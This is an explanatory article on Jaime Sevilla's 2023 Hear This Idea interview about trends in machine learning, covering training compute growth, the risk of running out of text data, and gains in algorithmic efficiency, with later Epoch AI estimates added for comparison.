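# Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning: the 2023 Hear This Idea Interview

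## What is this interview, and what does Sevilla argue in it?

*Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning* is a 90-minute interview released on 15 March 2023 as episode 60 of the podcast Hear This Idea. Fin Moorhouse, who hosts the show with Luca Righetti, interviews Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research group that gathers data on what goes into AI systems and uses it to forecast where the technology is heading. The interview is mostly about how much computing power developers use to train a system, how much text they train it on, and how fast better methods reduce the need for either.

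Moorhouse introduces the episode as the first in a series on AI and catastrophe, which he motivates with two premises. The first is that AI may become transformative within our lifetimes, changing society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The second is that transformative AI could bring catastrophe unless people are very careful about how they use it. He wanted this episode to give background on only the first premise, so a listener could accept every figure in it and still think that powerful AI would turn out fine.

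Moorhouse and Sevilla recorded the interview in Mexico City some weeks before its release. Moorhouse says in his introduction that "just this week" Google had cited Epoch's work when it announced a new AI service, the chatbot Bard. Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, announced Bard on 6 February and wrote that the scale of the largest AI computations was doubling every six months, Epoch's headline figure. So the conversation predates GPT-4, which OpenAI released the day before the episode came out, though the show notes mention the model.

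The published transcript reads like uncorrected speech recognition, so it needs to be used with care. Bard appears as "Bud", the guest as "Henry Sevilla", AI timelines as "AA timelines", and his colleagues Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil as "Tamai Masiroglu and a Care deal". Part of Sevilla's answer about timelines is attributed to Moorhouse. Some numbers are wrong too. One passage gives the training compute of 2014 AI systems as "two to the 19" operations, which is about half a million, where Sevilla must have meant ten to the 19. For any figure that matters, the study behind it is a safer source than the transcript.

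### How Epoch began

Epoch grew out of a doctoral student's side project, according to Henshall's (2024) TIME magazine article, *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*. Sevilla began a PhD in artificial intelligence at the University of Aberdeen in 2020. Stuck indoors by the pandemic, he noticed that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning. He and Pablo Villalobos, who had first heard him speak about AI at their old high school, spent their spare hours going through hundreds of papers and noting how much computing power and data each important system had used. Sevilla then paused his PhD and called for volunteers. The group published its findings in early 2022, and that April it met for a retreat, decided to become an organisation and chose a name with the help of a Twitter poll.

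The early money came from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. Sevilla told Hear This Idea that it had asked him to help with its AI forecasting models and had also given him some funding for his side projects. In June 2022 it gave Epoch $1,960,000, a grant that Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) lists under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so Epoch's first big funder was already worried about the technology. Open Philanthropy also employed Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasting model Sevilla relies on in the interview.

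Sevilla still runs the organisation as co-founder and chief executive, according to Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla*. Besides collecting data, Epoch now tests models and writes benchmarks, and part of its income comes from clients, including Google and the British government. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), he describes the group as neutral on whether advancing AI will benefit society. He also concedes that Epoch made a mistake by telling only the contributors who asked that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. His co-founder Marius Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety, and another co-founder, Besiroglu, left to start Mechanize, which aims to automate work.

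### Compute, data and algorithms

Sevilla defines machine learning for Moorhouse as the attempt to build programs that adapt to new tasks without a programmer spelling out how. The program is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training. During training, a language model predicts the next token in a text from what comes before it, and its parameters are adjusted according to how wrong the prediction was. A token is on average somewhat shorter than a word. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

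Sevilla traces progress to three inputs. One is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The biggest systems Sevilla had in mind in early 2023 had taken around 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Such systems, the most capable of their time or those trained with the most compute, are called frontier models.

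Data is the material a model learns from. Sevilla would like to measure its quality as well as its amount, but quality is hard to quantify, so Epoch mostly measures the amount.

Algorithmic efficiency captures improvements in method by measuring how little compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new design matches an old one's score with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Sevilla credits compute and algorithms with roughly equal shares of past progress. Data had not yet limited anyone's progress, because people could always assemble a bigger dataset.

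What turns these inputs into a forecast is the scaling law, a measured regularity that links a model's performance to its compute, data and number of parameters. Sevilla's short version is that an exponential increase in the inputs buys a linear increase in performance. With C for training compute, that is roughly

performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀ C

where researchers fit the constants a and b to models that already exist. Going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP improves the score by b. Going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ improves it by b again, at ten times the cost. (Published laws more often take the form of a power law, in which each tenfold rise in compute removes the same fraction of the avoidable error. Over a few orders of magnitude the two look much alike.) Steady progress therefore takes exponential growth in the inputs, which is why Sevilla cares so much about doubling times, the time a growing quantity takes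 to double.

"Performance" in that formula means a technical score, such as how badly a language model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Researchers call this the pretraining loss, and lower is better. People outside the field mostly care whether the model can do something, and progress there can look abrupt. Sevilla gives the example of a series of image classifiers that mislabel a photograph of a cat until one gets it right, even though the probability assigned to "cat" has risen smoothly from model to model. He thinks many apparent jumps turn out to be gradual once someone finds the right measure. He doesn't know how often such a measure exists, or whether the abilities that matter most will arrive gradually. If they arrive abruptly, people may be able to tell from trends in the inputs that an ability is coming, but not when.

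### The argument in outline

About an hour in, Sevilla names three things he wants listeners to remember. First, training compute has doubled every six months for about ten years and may continue to do so. Second, data may run out this decade or next, but he expects developers to get more out of the data they have, so scaling need not end there. Third, the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision (AI that deals with images) has halved every nine months over the past decade, with hints of faster gains in other areas.

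The trends in compute and algorithms multiply. Training compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year, and halving the compute needed for a given level of performance every nine months is a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Together they give roughly tenfold annual growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen starting date. Sevilla does not do this calculation in the interview, though Moorhouse remarks that one is in some sense multiplying the two. The estimate is rough because the efficiency figure comes from image recognition and the compute figure from machine learning as a whole.

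Sevilla concludes from all this that the next decade should bring "very new, exciting developments every year", and he would be surprised if scaling laws suddenly stopped holding. But he thinks size alone may not overcome some limitations of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. He says a transformer could not write a book, because by the second chapter it would have lost track of the first, and that for any given transformer there are numbers too long for it to add. He suggests that a scratchpad for intermediate notes or a connection to a programming terminal might fix this. He does not know whether that would be enough, but he finds it significant that he cannot dismiss the idea as ridiculous.

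This conclusion is more modest than the premise Moorhouse set out to examine, since a decade of exciting developments could pass without anything like an industrial revolution. Forecasting such a revolution requires an estimate of how much compute transformative AI would take, and Sevilla calls that estimate the weakest part of the forecasting models he relies on. He gives a median date of around 2043, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the measured trends.

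### The research he wanted

Sevilla says he has "way too many" projects he would like others to take up. Within Epoch's own field, he wants to know which tasks AI will automate first, given how many people were surprised that making art came so early. He also wants to know where the world's compute is and how quickly new factories could add to it. Another question is how much extra research effort speeds up progress, since ten times the resources will not make research ten times faster when a field runs short of people who can work on the problem and chips for their experiments. Outside that field, he hopes for work on the statistics of record values, social movements against AI, and historical analogues such as electricity, the internet and the management of nuclear weapons.

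Epoch has since taken up several of these questions itself, and its most concrete answer concerns the location of compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The estimates are based on customs records, and according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself. The Chinese figure is probably the less certain of the two. In April 2026 Epoch estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents, had been smuggled into China through 2025. Its middle estimate would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

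Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) provides survey evidence on automation, based on 1,106 employed Americans' answers about ten common work tasks. Among people who do each task, the share using AI ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing software and computer systems. But this is still some way from automation. Even in software design, only about one worker in ten said that AI did all or nearly all of the task.

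Sevilla was too modest when he listed the statistics of records among the things Epoch had no expertise in. A month after the episode, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) published a study of them, *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. Speedrunners compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, and their records are plentiful and well documented. The dataset contains 1,731 of them in 25 categories. Erdil and Sevilla found that the size of the t-th improvement to a record falls roughly as t to the power −1.3, so the tenth improvement is about a twentieth of the first. Forecasts based on this pattern had an average error of 0.59%, compared with 0.77% for assuming that the record would stand.

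They then fitted the same kind of model to machine-learning benchmarks, measuring error rates on a log-odds scale. The exponent was only about −0.57, which makes the tenth improvement roughly a quarter of the first. Improvements that shrink this slowly add up without limit, and Erdil and Sevilla concluded that the benchmarks were far from saturation and that sudden large jumps were unlikely, though possible. The evidence is thin because no benchmark in the set had more than 13 improvements, too few to establish that a power law was the right curve.

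At the start of the interview, Sevilla said he was stuck on how to join economists' models of growth to models of AI timelines, to see how automation might spread through the economy. This problem took longer. Epoch's attempt is *GATE* (2025), a simulation in which investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. It leaves out limits on data, the one input Sevilla had expected to run short.

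### AI art

Sevilla makes AI art as a side project, and Moorhouse closes by asking what will become of human artists. Sevilla thinks the best comparison is photography, which people first saw as a replacement for painting but which became an art with its own techniques and tradition. He expects the same of AI art, and he likes the prospect that people who never had time to learn another medium will be able to express themselves. He also sympathizes with artists' complaints. He recalls, while saying he is no expert, that singers objected to radio until new copyright norms let them earn a fair living from it. Moorhouse suggests that the harm is spread thinly over millions of artists, and Sevilla answers that human artists learn from other people's work too. But he sees a substantial difference, because nobody can stop a person from learning, while developers can choose to leave a picture out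 of a training set, and artists had very little say in that choice. American courts have yet to settle the question. In the first copyright class action against image-generation companies, the hearing on class certification and summary judgment has been postponed to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

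## How fast was training compute growing, and could it continue?

Developers seldom publish how many operations a training run took, so the six-month doubling time that Sevilla wants listeners to remember comes from estimates. Epoch makes them in two ways, both of which OpenAI had already used in 2018. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

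Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so utilisation is well below 100%. Sevilla leaves it out of the quick version he gives Moorhouse, but it matters a good deal. In *AI and Compute*, a 2022 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser assume that an Nvidia A100 chip performs 163 trillion operations a second, about half its advertised peak. At that speed, 7,600 A100s running for a year would perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

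The other method counts the operations directly. For a language model the usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Each token costs about two operations per parameter on its way forward through the network, a multiplication and an addition. It costs about four more on the way back, when the training program works out how to adjust each parameter. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens:

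6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Lohn and Musser give GPT-3's total as 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, where one petaFLOPS-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. That equals 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The match mostly confirms the arithmetic, since OpenAI reached its total by the same kind of count. Applying both methods to the same model is a better check. Sevilla told Hear This Idea that Epoch did this for part of its data and got similar answers.

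### Three eras

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected such estimates for 123 milestone systems published since 1952. They plotted the logarithm of training compute against publication date and fitted straight lines, whose slopes give the doubling times.

| Period | Systems in the fit | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
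| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Late 2015 to 2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

Before 2010, training compute grew at close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sevilla infers that researchers in those decades were getting better computers for their money, not spending more on training. Then deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, began to work. He mentions AlexNet, a 2012 network that beat every other system at recognising images, and says people responded by buying more chips.

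In late 2015 a group of much larger models appeared, beginning with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. Sevilla and colleagues think big companies' larger budgets let them break the earlier trend. They give the size of the jump as 10- to 100-fold in their abstract but 100- to 1,000-fold in their conclusion.

Sevilla and colleagues used this split to explain why earlier estimates differed so widely. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, had found from 15 systems that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Alex Lyzhov later put the doubling time at more than two years for 2018 to 2020, noting that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues argue that both analyses included too few models and assumed a single trend. A trend line will look very steep if it starts among ordinary models and ends among giant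 ones, but it can look almost flat if it connects two giant models a few years apart.

But the split is also the least certain part of the paper. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large models by intuition, then found a statistical threshold to justify the choice. They say they "are not confident in the distinction", and that the slower growth among large models may be noise. When they started the large-scale trend in 2016 and included 19 models, the doubling time was 10.7 months, with a range of 7.9 to 25.6. Pooling all models since 2010 gave a doubling time of 5.6 months. Among only the models that set a new record for compute, growth was as fast after September 2015 as before.

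Sevilla gives a simpler account in the interview. He dates the arrival of the giant models to around 2014, more than a year too early. He also says that compute for "state of the art" systems grows fourfold a year, but that rate matches the paper's 5.7-month doubling time for regular models. Compute for the largest models doubled every ten months, or grew about 2.3-fold a year. Later data supported his simpler account of growth. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, he put growth at 4× a year for notable models and said that the very largest were growing at a similar rate.

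### Five orders of magnitude in ten years

Sevilla tells Moorhouse that a simple extrapolation makes the biggest training runs about five orders of magnitude larger in ten years, roughly what a six-month doubling time would imply. Doubling every six months actually gives 20 doublings in ten years, a factor of about a million, or six orders of magnitude. Doubling every ten months gives 12 doublings, a factor of about 4,000, or 3.6 orders of magnitude. Growth of five orders of magnitude would need a doubling time of a little over seven months.

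He gets five because the projection he is describing has a slowdown in it. Epoch AI simulated 10,000 possible paths for training compute, each of which starts near the six-month trend and drifts back towards Moore's law. The growth rate at time t is a weighted average (a geometric mean) of the fast and slow rates, with this weight on the fast one:

w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2 × (R − 2022)²))

R is the "reversion date", when growth becomes more like Moore's law than like the recent trend. Epoch considered three scenarios for how quickly computing gets cheaper. The fast trend lasts about another 8, 12 or 18 years in these scenarios, which Epoch weighted at 75%, 20% and 5%. Epoch intended w to equal one half at the reversion date, but the formula gives about 0.61, so growth slows slightly later than intended. In the median path, compute doubles about every six and a half months from 2025 to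 2030, and every nine or ten months in the 2030s.

So far this projection has been too low. Its median for the largest run of 2025 was 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July of that year, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, more than three times the top of the range.

Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so Grok 4 took roughly 25 times as much. The two models were released 28 months apart, so compute grew by 25^(12/28), or about 4×, a year. Doubling every ten months would have produced a sevenfold rise over the same period. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but Epoch's fit to all frontier language models since 2020 is steeper still, at 5× a year with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

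Sevilla's starting point was also already out of date. He put the biggest systems of early 2023 at around 10²⁴ FLOP, but OpenAI was about to release GPT-4, which had used about twenty times as much training compute. Growth of five orders of magnitude from his figure gives 10²⁹ FLOP in 2033, which is 200 times the compute used for Grok 4. Training compute would grow by that factor in a little over three years at 5× a year, and in just under six at 2.5× a year, so the forecast would look cautious even if growth slowed sharply.

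According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, however, a three-month training run larger than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP cannot be done efficiently with present technology, because moving data within and between the chips takes longer than the arithmetic. Reaching 10²⁹ FLOP would need longer runs or better hardware.

### Why growth has to slow

Moorhouse suggests that growth must slow once AI training takes up a large share of the world's computing power, since nobody can use more than 100% of it. Sevilla agrees with the general argument that "this can't go on", because at some point the trend would need more resources than the whole economy has. But he prefers to think about chip production. Machine learning chips are specialised and take time to make, and manufacturers can expand and divert resources from other work only up to a point.

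How quickly training costs grow depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper. Epoch had studied this, though Sevilla gives no rate in the interview and recommends treating the work with some skepticism. In a 2022 study for Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu examined 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most models. Among these GPUs, released between 2006 and 2021, computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. It doubled every 2.07 years among the GPUs that researchers typically used for machine learning.

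If compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it grows by about 32% a year. If training compute grows fourfold each year, spending has to triple each year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $5 million to about $300 billion in ten years.

Lohn and Musser had made a stronger version of this case in January 2022. They estimated that if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had reported, the cost of a model would pass the $3.5 billion price of the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory, in October 2022, and the entire GDP of the United States in June 2026. Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027. The supply of GPUs would also run short, because by the end of 2025 a single model would need every GPU in every data centre for three years.

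They also describe an engineering problem. The largest models no longer fit on one chip, and each copy of the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model was spread over 280 chips. The chips have to pass results to one another, and this traffic gets worse as more chips are used.

Lohn and Musser thought the slowdown might already have begun. GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days where the trend predicted 20,000, and the few larger models announced since then did not seem to have caught up with the trend. They were right about the 3.4-month trend, which would have required more than a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021, about four times what GPT-4 needed. But training compute could still grow very fast at a slower rate, and developers began spending far more on it just after Lohn and Musser advised relying less on raw compute.

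Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, compared with 32% a year in the older data. Nearly all of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Some of the difference between the two rates may be due to method, because the new figure weights each chip by its sales and values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made.

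Epoch at least avoids one common exaggeration by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits used for each number. Chipmakers gain speed by using fewer bits, so a measure that ignores this counts less precise arithmetic as progress. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises "Huang's law", a popular claim about the speed of Nvidia's progress, for mixing 16-bit and 4-bit performance, which nearly doubles the apparent rate.

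Training frontier models has become more expensive despite better chips. If compute grows 5× a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute as the year before, spending must grow about 3.4× a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5× a year.

### The longest sensible training run

A developer can also get more compute from the same chips by running them longer. Sevilla says this has a limit, because a developer who starts later can use better hardware and overtake one who started earlier. Epoch estimated that training runs should last less than 15 months.

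The reasoning comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants a finished model by time T. The speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, so a run that starts at time S gets

compute per dollar = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H₀ is the speed a dollar buys at time zero. A later start raises the middle term and shrinks the last one. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

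T − S = 1/g

With hardware improving at a rate of 0.281 a year, the best length for a training run is about 3.6 years. Better algorithms are also a reason to wait before starting a run. Sevilla and colleagues add 0.541 a year for them, which brings the total to 0.822 and shortens the best length to 1.2 years.

Sevilla tells Moorhouse that this limit accounts for growing budgets, but the calculation behind it leaves them out. Adding them shortens the best run length to 6.5 months, in a version that Epoch corrected three months after the episode. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues thought growing budgets would stop mattering if a developer could add new chips during the run. Epoch analyzed that case properly in May 2026 and got 10.2 months. None of these limits would have constrained developers in 2023, when by Sevilla's account high-end runs lasted two to six months.

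However, Epoch AI later found that training times for frontier language models had grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020. It also updated the limit, assuming that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.35×. The two continuous growth rates sum to 1.40 a year, which gives a best run length of 8.6 months. On these trends, the largest runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a looser limit of one year, which runs would reach around 2029.

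After that, growth in training compute would have to come entirely from more and better chips. Epoch attributes about a third of recent growth to longer runs, but its own rates suggest only about a fifth, comparing a 1.4-fold rise in run length with a 4.8-fold rise in compute on a logarithmic scale. For models held to a fixed one-year run, Epoch estimates growth of 3.2× a year instead of 4.8×, which would be noticeably slower but still much faster than Moore's law.

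### The strain on chip supply

By late 2026, the supply of chips was growing more slowly than the trend in training compute. According to Epoch's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if the leading labs take a larger share of the world's chips, but that share can't exceed 100%, the limit Moorhouse pointed out.

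Frontier labs still have some room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute had less than half. If the top two start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they will hold about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, growing 4× a year would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about a trillion dollars. Josh You thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

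Sevilla pointed out that chips take time to make, and Epoch AI has since guessed that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between deciding to build and having the compute. On the trend at the time of that estimate, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the longer lead times push that to about 2035. The estimate covers a company's whole stock of chips, and a lab could still grow its largest training run faster by giving that run a larger share of them.

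Recently, though, labs may have relied less on increasing training compute. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but expected GPT-6 to reverse this. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI wrote that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was a likely reason.

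Even so, the labs kept buying more compute. You estimates that OpenAI's total grew about fourfold in 2025, and according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's quarterly bill for computing had reached almost $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Much of a lab's compute goes to serving users, and even within research and development, the final training run takes only a minority of the spending, as Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Sevilla's measure counts only the final run, so it can stall while a lab's research budget keeps growing. It has also become harder to check, because, as You notes, Epoch has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The evidence for fivefold growth is therefore much better up to that point than after it.

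## Would data run out, and how much did better algorithms add?

A bigger training run needs more text as well as more chips. Sevilla told Hear This Idea that the top language models of early 2023 learned from about a trillion words, roughly a thousandth of the text on indexed websites. The share was probably closer to one 200th, since Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that indexed websites hold about 220 trillion words. Their range of 52 trillion to 6,500 trillion words is wide enough to allow for the thousandth he gave in the interview.

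### How long the text would last

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. One continues the historical trend, in which language datasets doubled every 15.8 months, or grew about 69% a year. The largest had reached 2 trillion words by October 2022. The other starts from Epoch's forecast of training compute and works out how much text would make the best use of it. Under the scaling laws of the time,

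best dataset size ∝ √(training compute)

so a developer with four times the compute wants twice the text.

Supply is harder to estimate, because nobody records everything people write. Villalobos and colleagues combined five estimates, ranging from 96 trillion words in the web archive Common Crawl to 146,000 trillion for recorded speech. They assumed that each internet user writes a constant amount, so user-written text grows only as more people come online. They thought a single rich company such as Google could very likely obtain about 100 trillion words. Collecting 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort lasting years and practices such as recording everyone's text messages and phone calls.

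They made a separate estimate for high-quality text, which they defined as text that has passed some test of usefulness, such as books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and web pages that readers have voted up.

| | Stock in 2022 (words) | Range | Growth a year | Runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 9 trillion | 4.6 to 17 trillion | 4% to 5% | 2023 to 2027 |
| Low-quality text | 741 trillion | 69 to 71,000 trillion | 6.4% to 17.5% | 2030 to 2050 |

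The transcript quotes Sevilla as saying that the stock of data grows by "6% to 70%" a year, but he almost certainly said "seventeen." If text grew by 70% a year, it would keep pace with demand and there would be no shortage to forecast.

A simple calculation comes close to the published dates. If the largest dataset starts at 2 trillion words and grows 69% a year, while the high-quality stock starts at 9 trillion and grows 4.5%, they meet when

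2 × 1.69ᵗ = 9 × 1.045ᵗ

which gives t ≈ 3.1 years, or about the end of 2025. The same sum for low-quality text, growing at the central estimate of 7% a year, gives 13 years, or about 2035. Sevilla's version in the interview is looser. He expects high-quality text to run out "somewhere in this decade" and low-quality text in the next, whereas the paper has the high-quality stock almost surely gone before 2027 if trends continued.

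In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues revised the forecast. Researchers had by then found that carefully filtered web pages could be as good for training as books and encyclopedias, and that a model could go through the same text several times and still learn from it. So the revised forecast uses a single stock of usable public text, estimated at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

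The first of those years is nearly over, and there is no clear sign that a shortage of text has stopped progress. The evidence is indirect, since frontier labs rarely disclose what they train on. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, warn that pretraining would lose its main source of improvement if synthetic data proved to be of limited use, because nobody is producing another internet's worth of text and cleaning up the existing text can only help so much. They say they have no active reason to think this is happening, but they did not test it.

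### Making do with less

Sevilla expected a data shortage to make developers more inventive. He mentioned transcribing YouTube videos, having models write their own training text, and pruning, which means throwing out the less useful part of a dataset.

The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had already transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4. At 150 words a minute, that comes to about 9 billion words, or less than 1% of a trillion.

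Pruning training data has become routine. Patel and Han describe how the builders of open datasets train a classifier, a small model that sorts text, to predict which pages will improve a language model. But a developer who filters very strictly has to train the model on the remaining text dozens of times, and a large model may learn more from a larger amount of lower-quality text.

Labs also widely use synthetic data, which is text written by a model. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes a move from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks developers want their models to do well. In a related technique, distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the original BERT model for 3% of its training compute. But BERT had to be trained first, so this saving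 is better evidence of how little compute others need to catch up than of how far the frontier can move.

Sevilla was optimistic because people need far fewer words than models do. Epoch had worked out "just for fun" that a child hears about 140 million words before adulthood, or some 21,000 a day. A model trained on a trillion words has had about 7,000 times as many, so learning from less must be possible, and Sevilla called humans the living proof. Moorhouse objected that people also learn from other kinds of data, and Sevilla agreed. This weakens the comparison a good deal, because a model trained on text has only words to learn from.

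### Measuring better algorithms

Over the previous decade, Sevilla said, better algorithms had mostly saved compute and had done much less to save data. One of his examples is the rectified linear unit, a step inside a neural network that computes

f(x) = max(0, x)

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers had been using more complicated functions, but this simple one worked well enough with less computation.

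Sevilla objects that the traditional comparison, which trains an old network and a new one to the same score, understates progress. Transformers are not very efficient when trained only to the level of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier; they "shine" on harder tasks at larger scale. So in their 2022 study of computer vision, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how much compute an old design would need to match a modern one. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, the figure Sevilla wants listeners to remember. OpenAI had earlier estimated 16 months.

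Effective compute grew about tenfold a year on these figures, 4× from compute and 2.5× from algorithms. Because the two rates multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, 0.60 for compute and 0.40 for algorithms. This is close to the even split Sevilla gives in the interview (the transcript has only "they are like 50"). The data don't support a more precise split, because Erdil and Besiroglu's 95% interval for the time algorithms take to double effective compute ran from 4 to 25 months. That would put the contribution of algorithms anywhere from about a fifth to three fifths.

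In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute language models needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a similar rate, equal to a gain of 2.8× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with a guess of about 4× a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a figure of about 3× a year that Hans Gundlach and colleagues derived from falling prices.

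Ho has since become much less sure of his own number. He had assumed that every lab had equally good software at any given date, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction. For instance, a lab with better methods may also choose to train bigger models, and then the statistics cannot separate the two advantages. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and says the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower, which would make the halving time about six years instead of eight months.

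### Gains that grow with scale

Multiplying compute by efficiency also assumes that a better algorithm cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every size of training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training a modern transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

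If a power law connects those two points, the gain grows with training compute C as

gain ∝ C^0.42

At 10²³ FLOP, the transformer's advantage would be about 14,000×, the same order of magnitude as the more than 20,000× that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their full results. As long as developers quadruple their compute every year, the transformer's measured advantage grows by 4^0.42, or about 1.8×, a year, even if nobody invents anything. An analyst who compares models from different years would count that growth as algorithmic progress.

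Nearly all of the 20,000-fold gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. This balance is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the DeepMind model that introduced it in 2022. GPT-3 had learned from fewer than two tokens per parameter, and DeepMind recommended about 20. The other changes on Gundlach and colleagues' list added little. Sevilla had mentioned both the transformer and Chinchilla scaling in the interview. He had also recognized that transformers need scale, which he took as a reason to think that older studies underrated algorithms. But the need for scale is also a reason to doubt that algorithms and compute contribute separately, because most of the transformer's advantage would not have appeared without the growth in compute.

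This result also needs some caution because Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at or below 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTM. The figure for 10²³ FLOP is therefore an extrapolation over at least five orders of magnitude. They also left out better data and training after pretraining. Their overall estimate is 2.23× a year, a little below Erdil and Besiroglu's rate for computer vision.

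Scale inflates an estimate more when the models being compared are further apart in time. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suspects that AI companies compare each new model with the previous year's methods, so only one year's growth in compute can distort the result. In an example with invented numbers, a company measures a gain of about 3×, but the gain is 2.5× when it tests the new methods at the previous year's scale. A comparison that reaches back to the LSTM includes many years of growth in compute, so the distortion is larger.

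### Better data or better algorithms?

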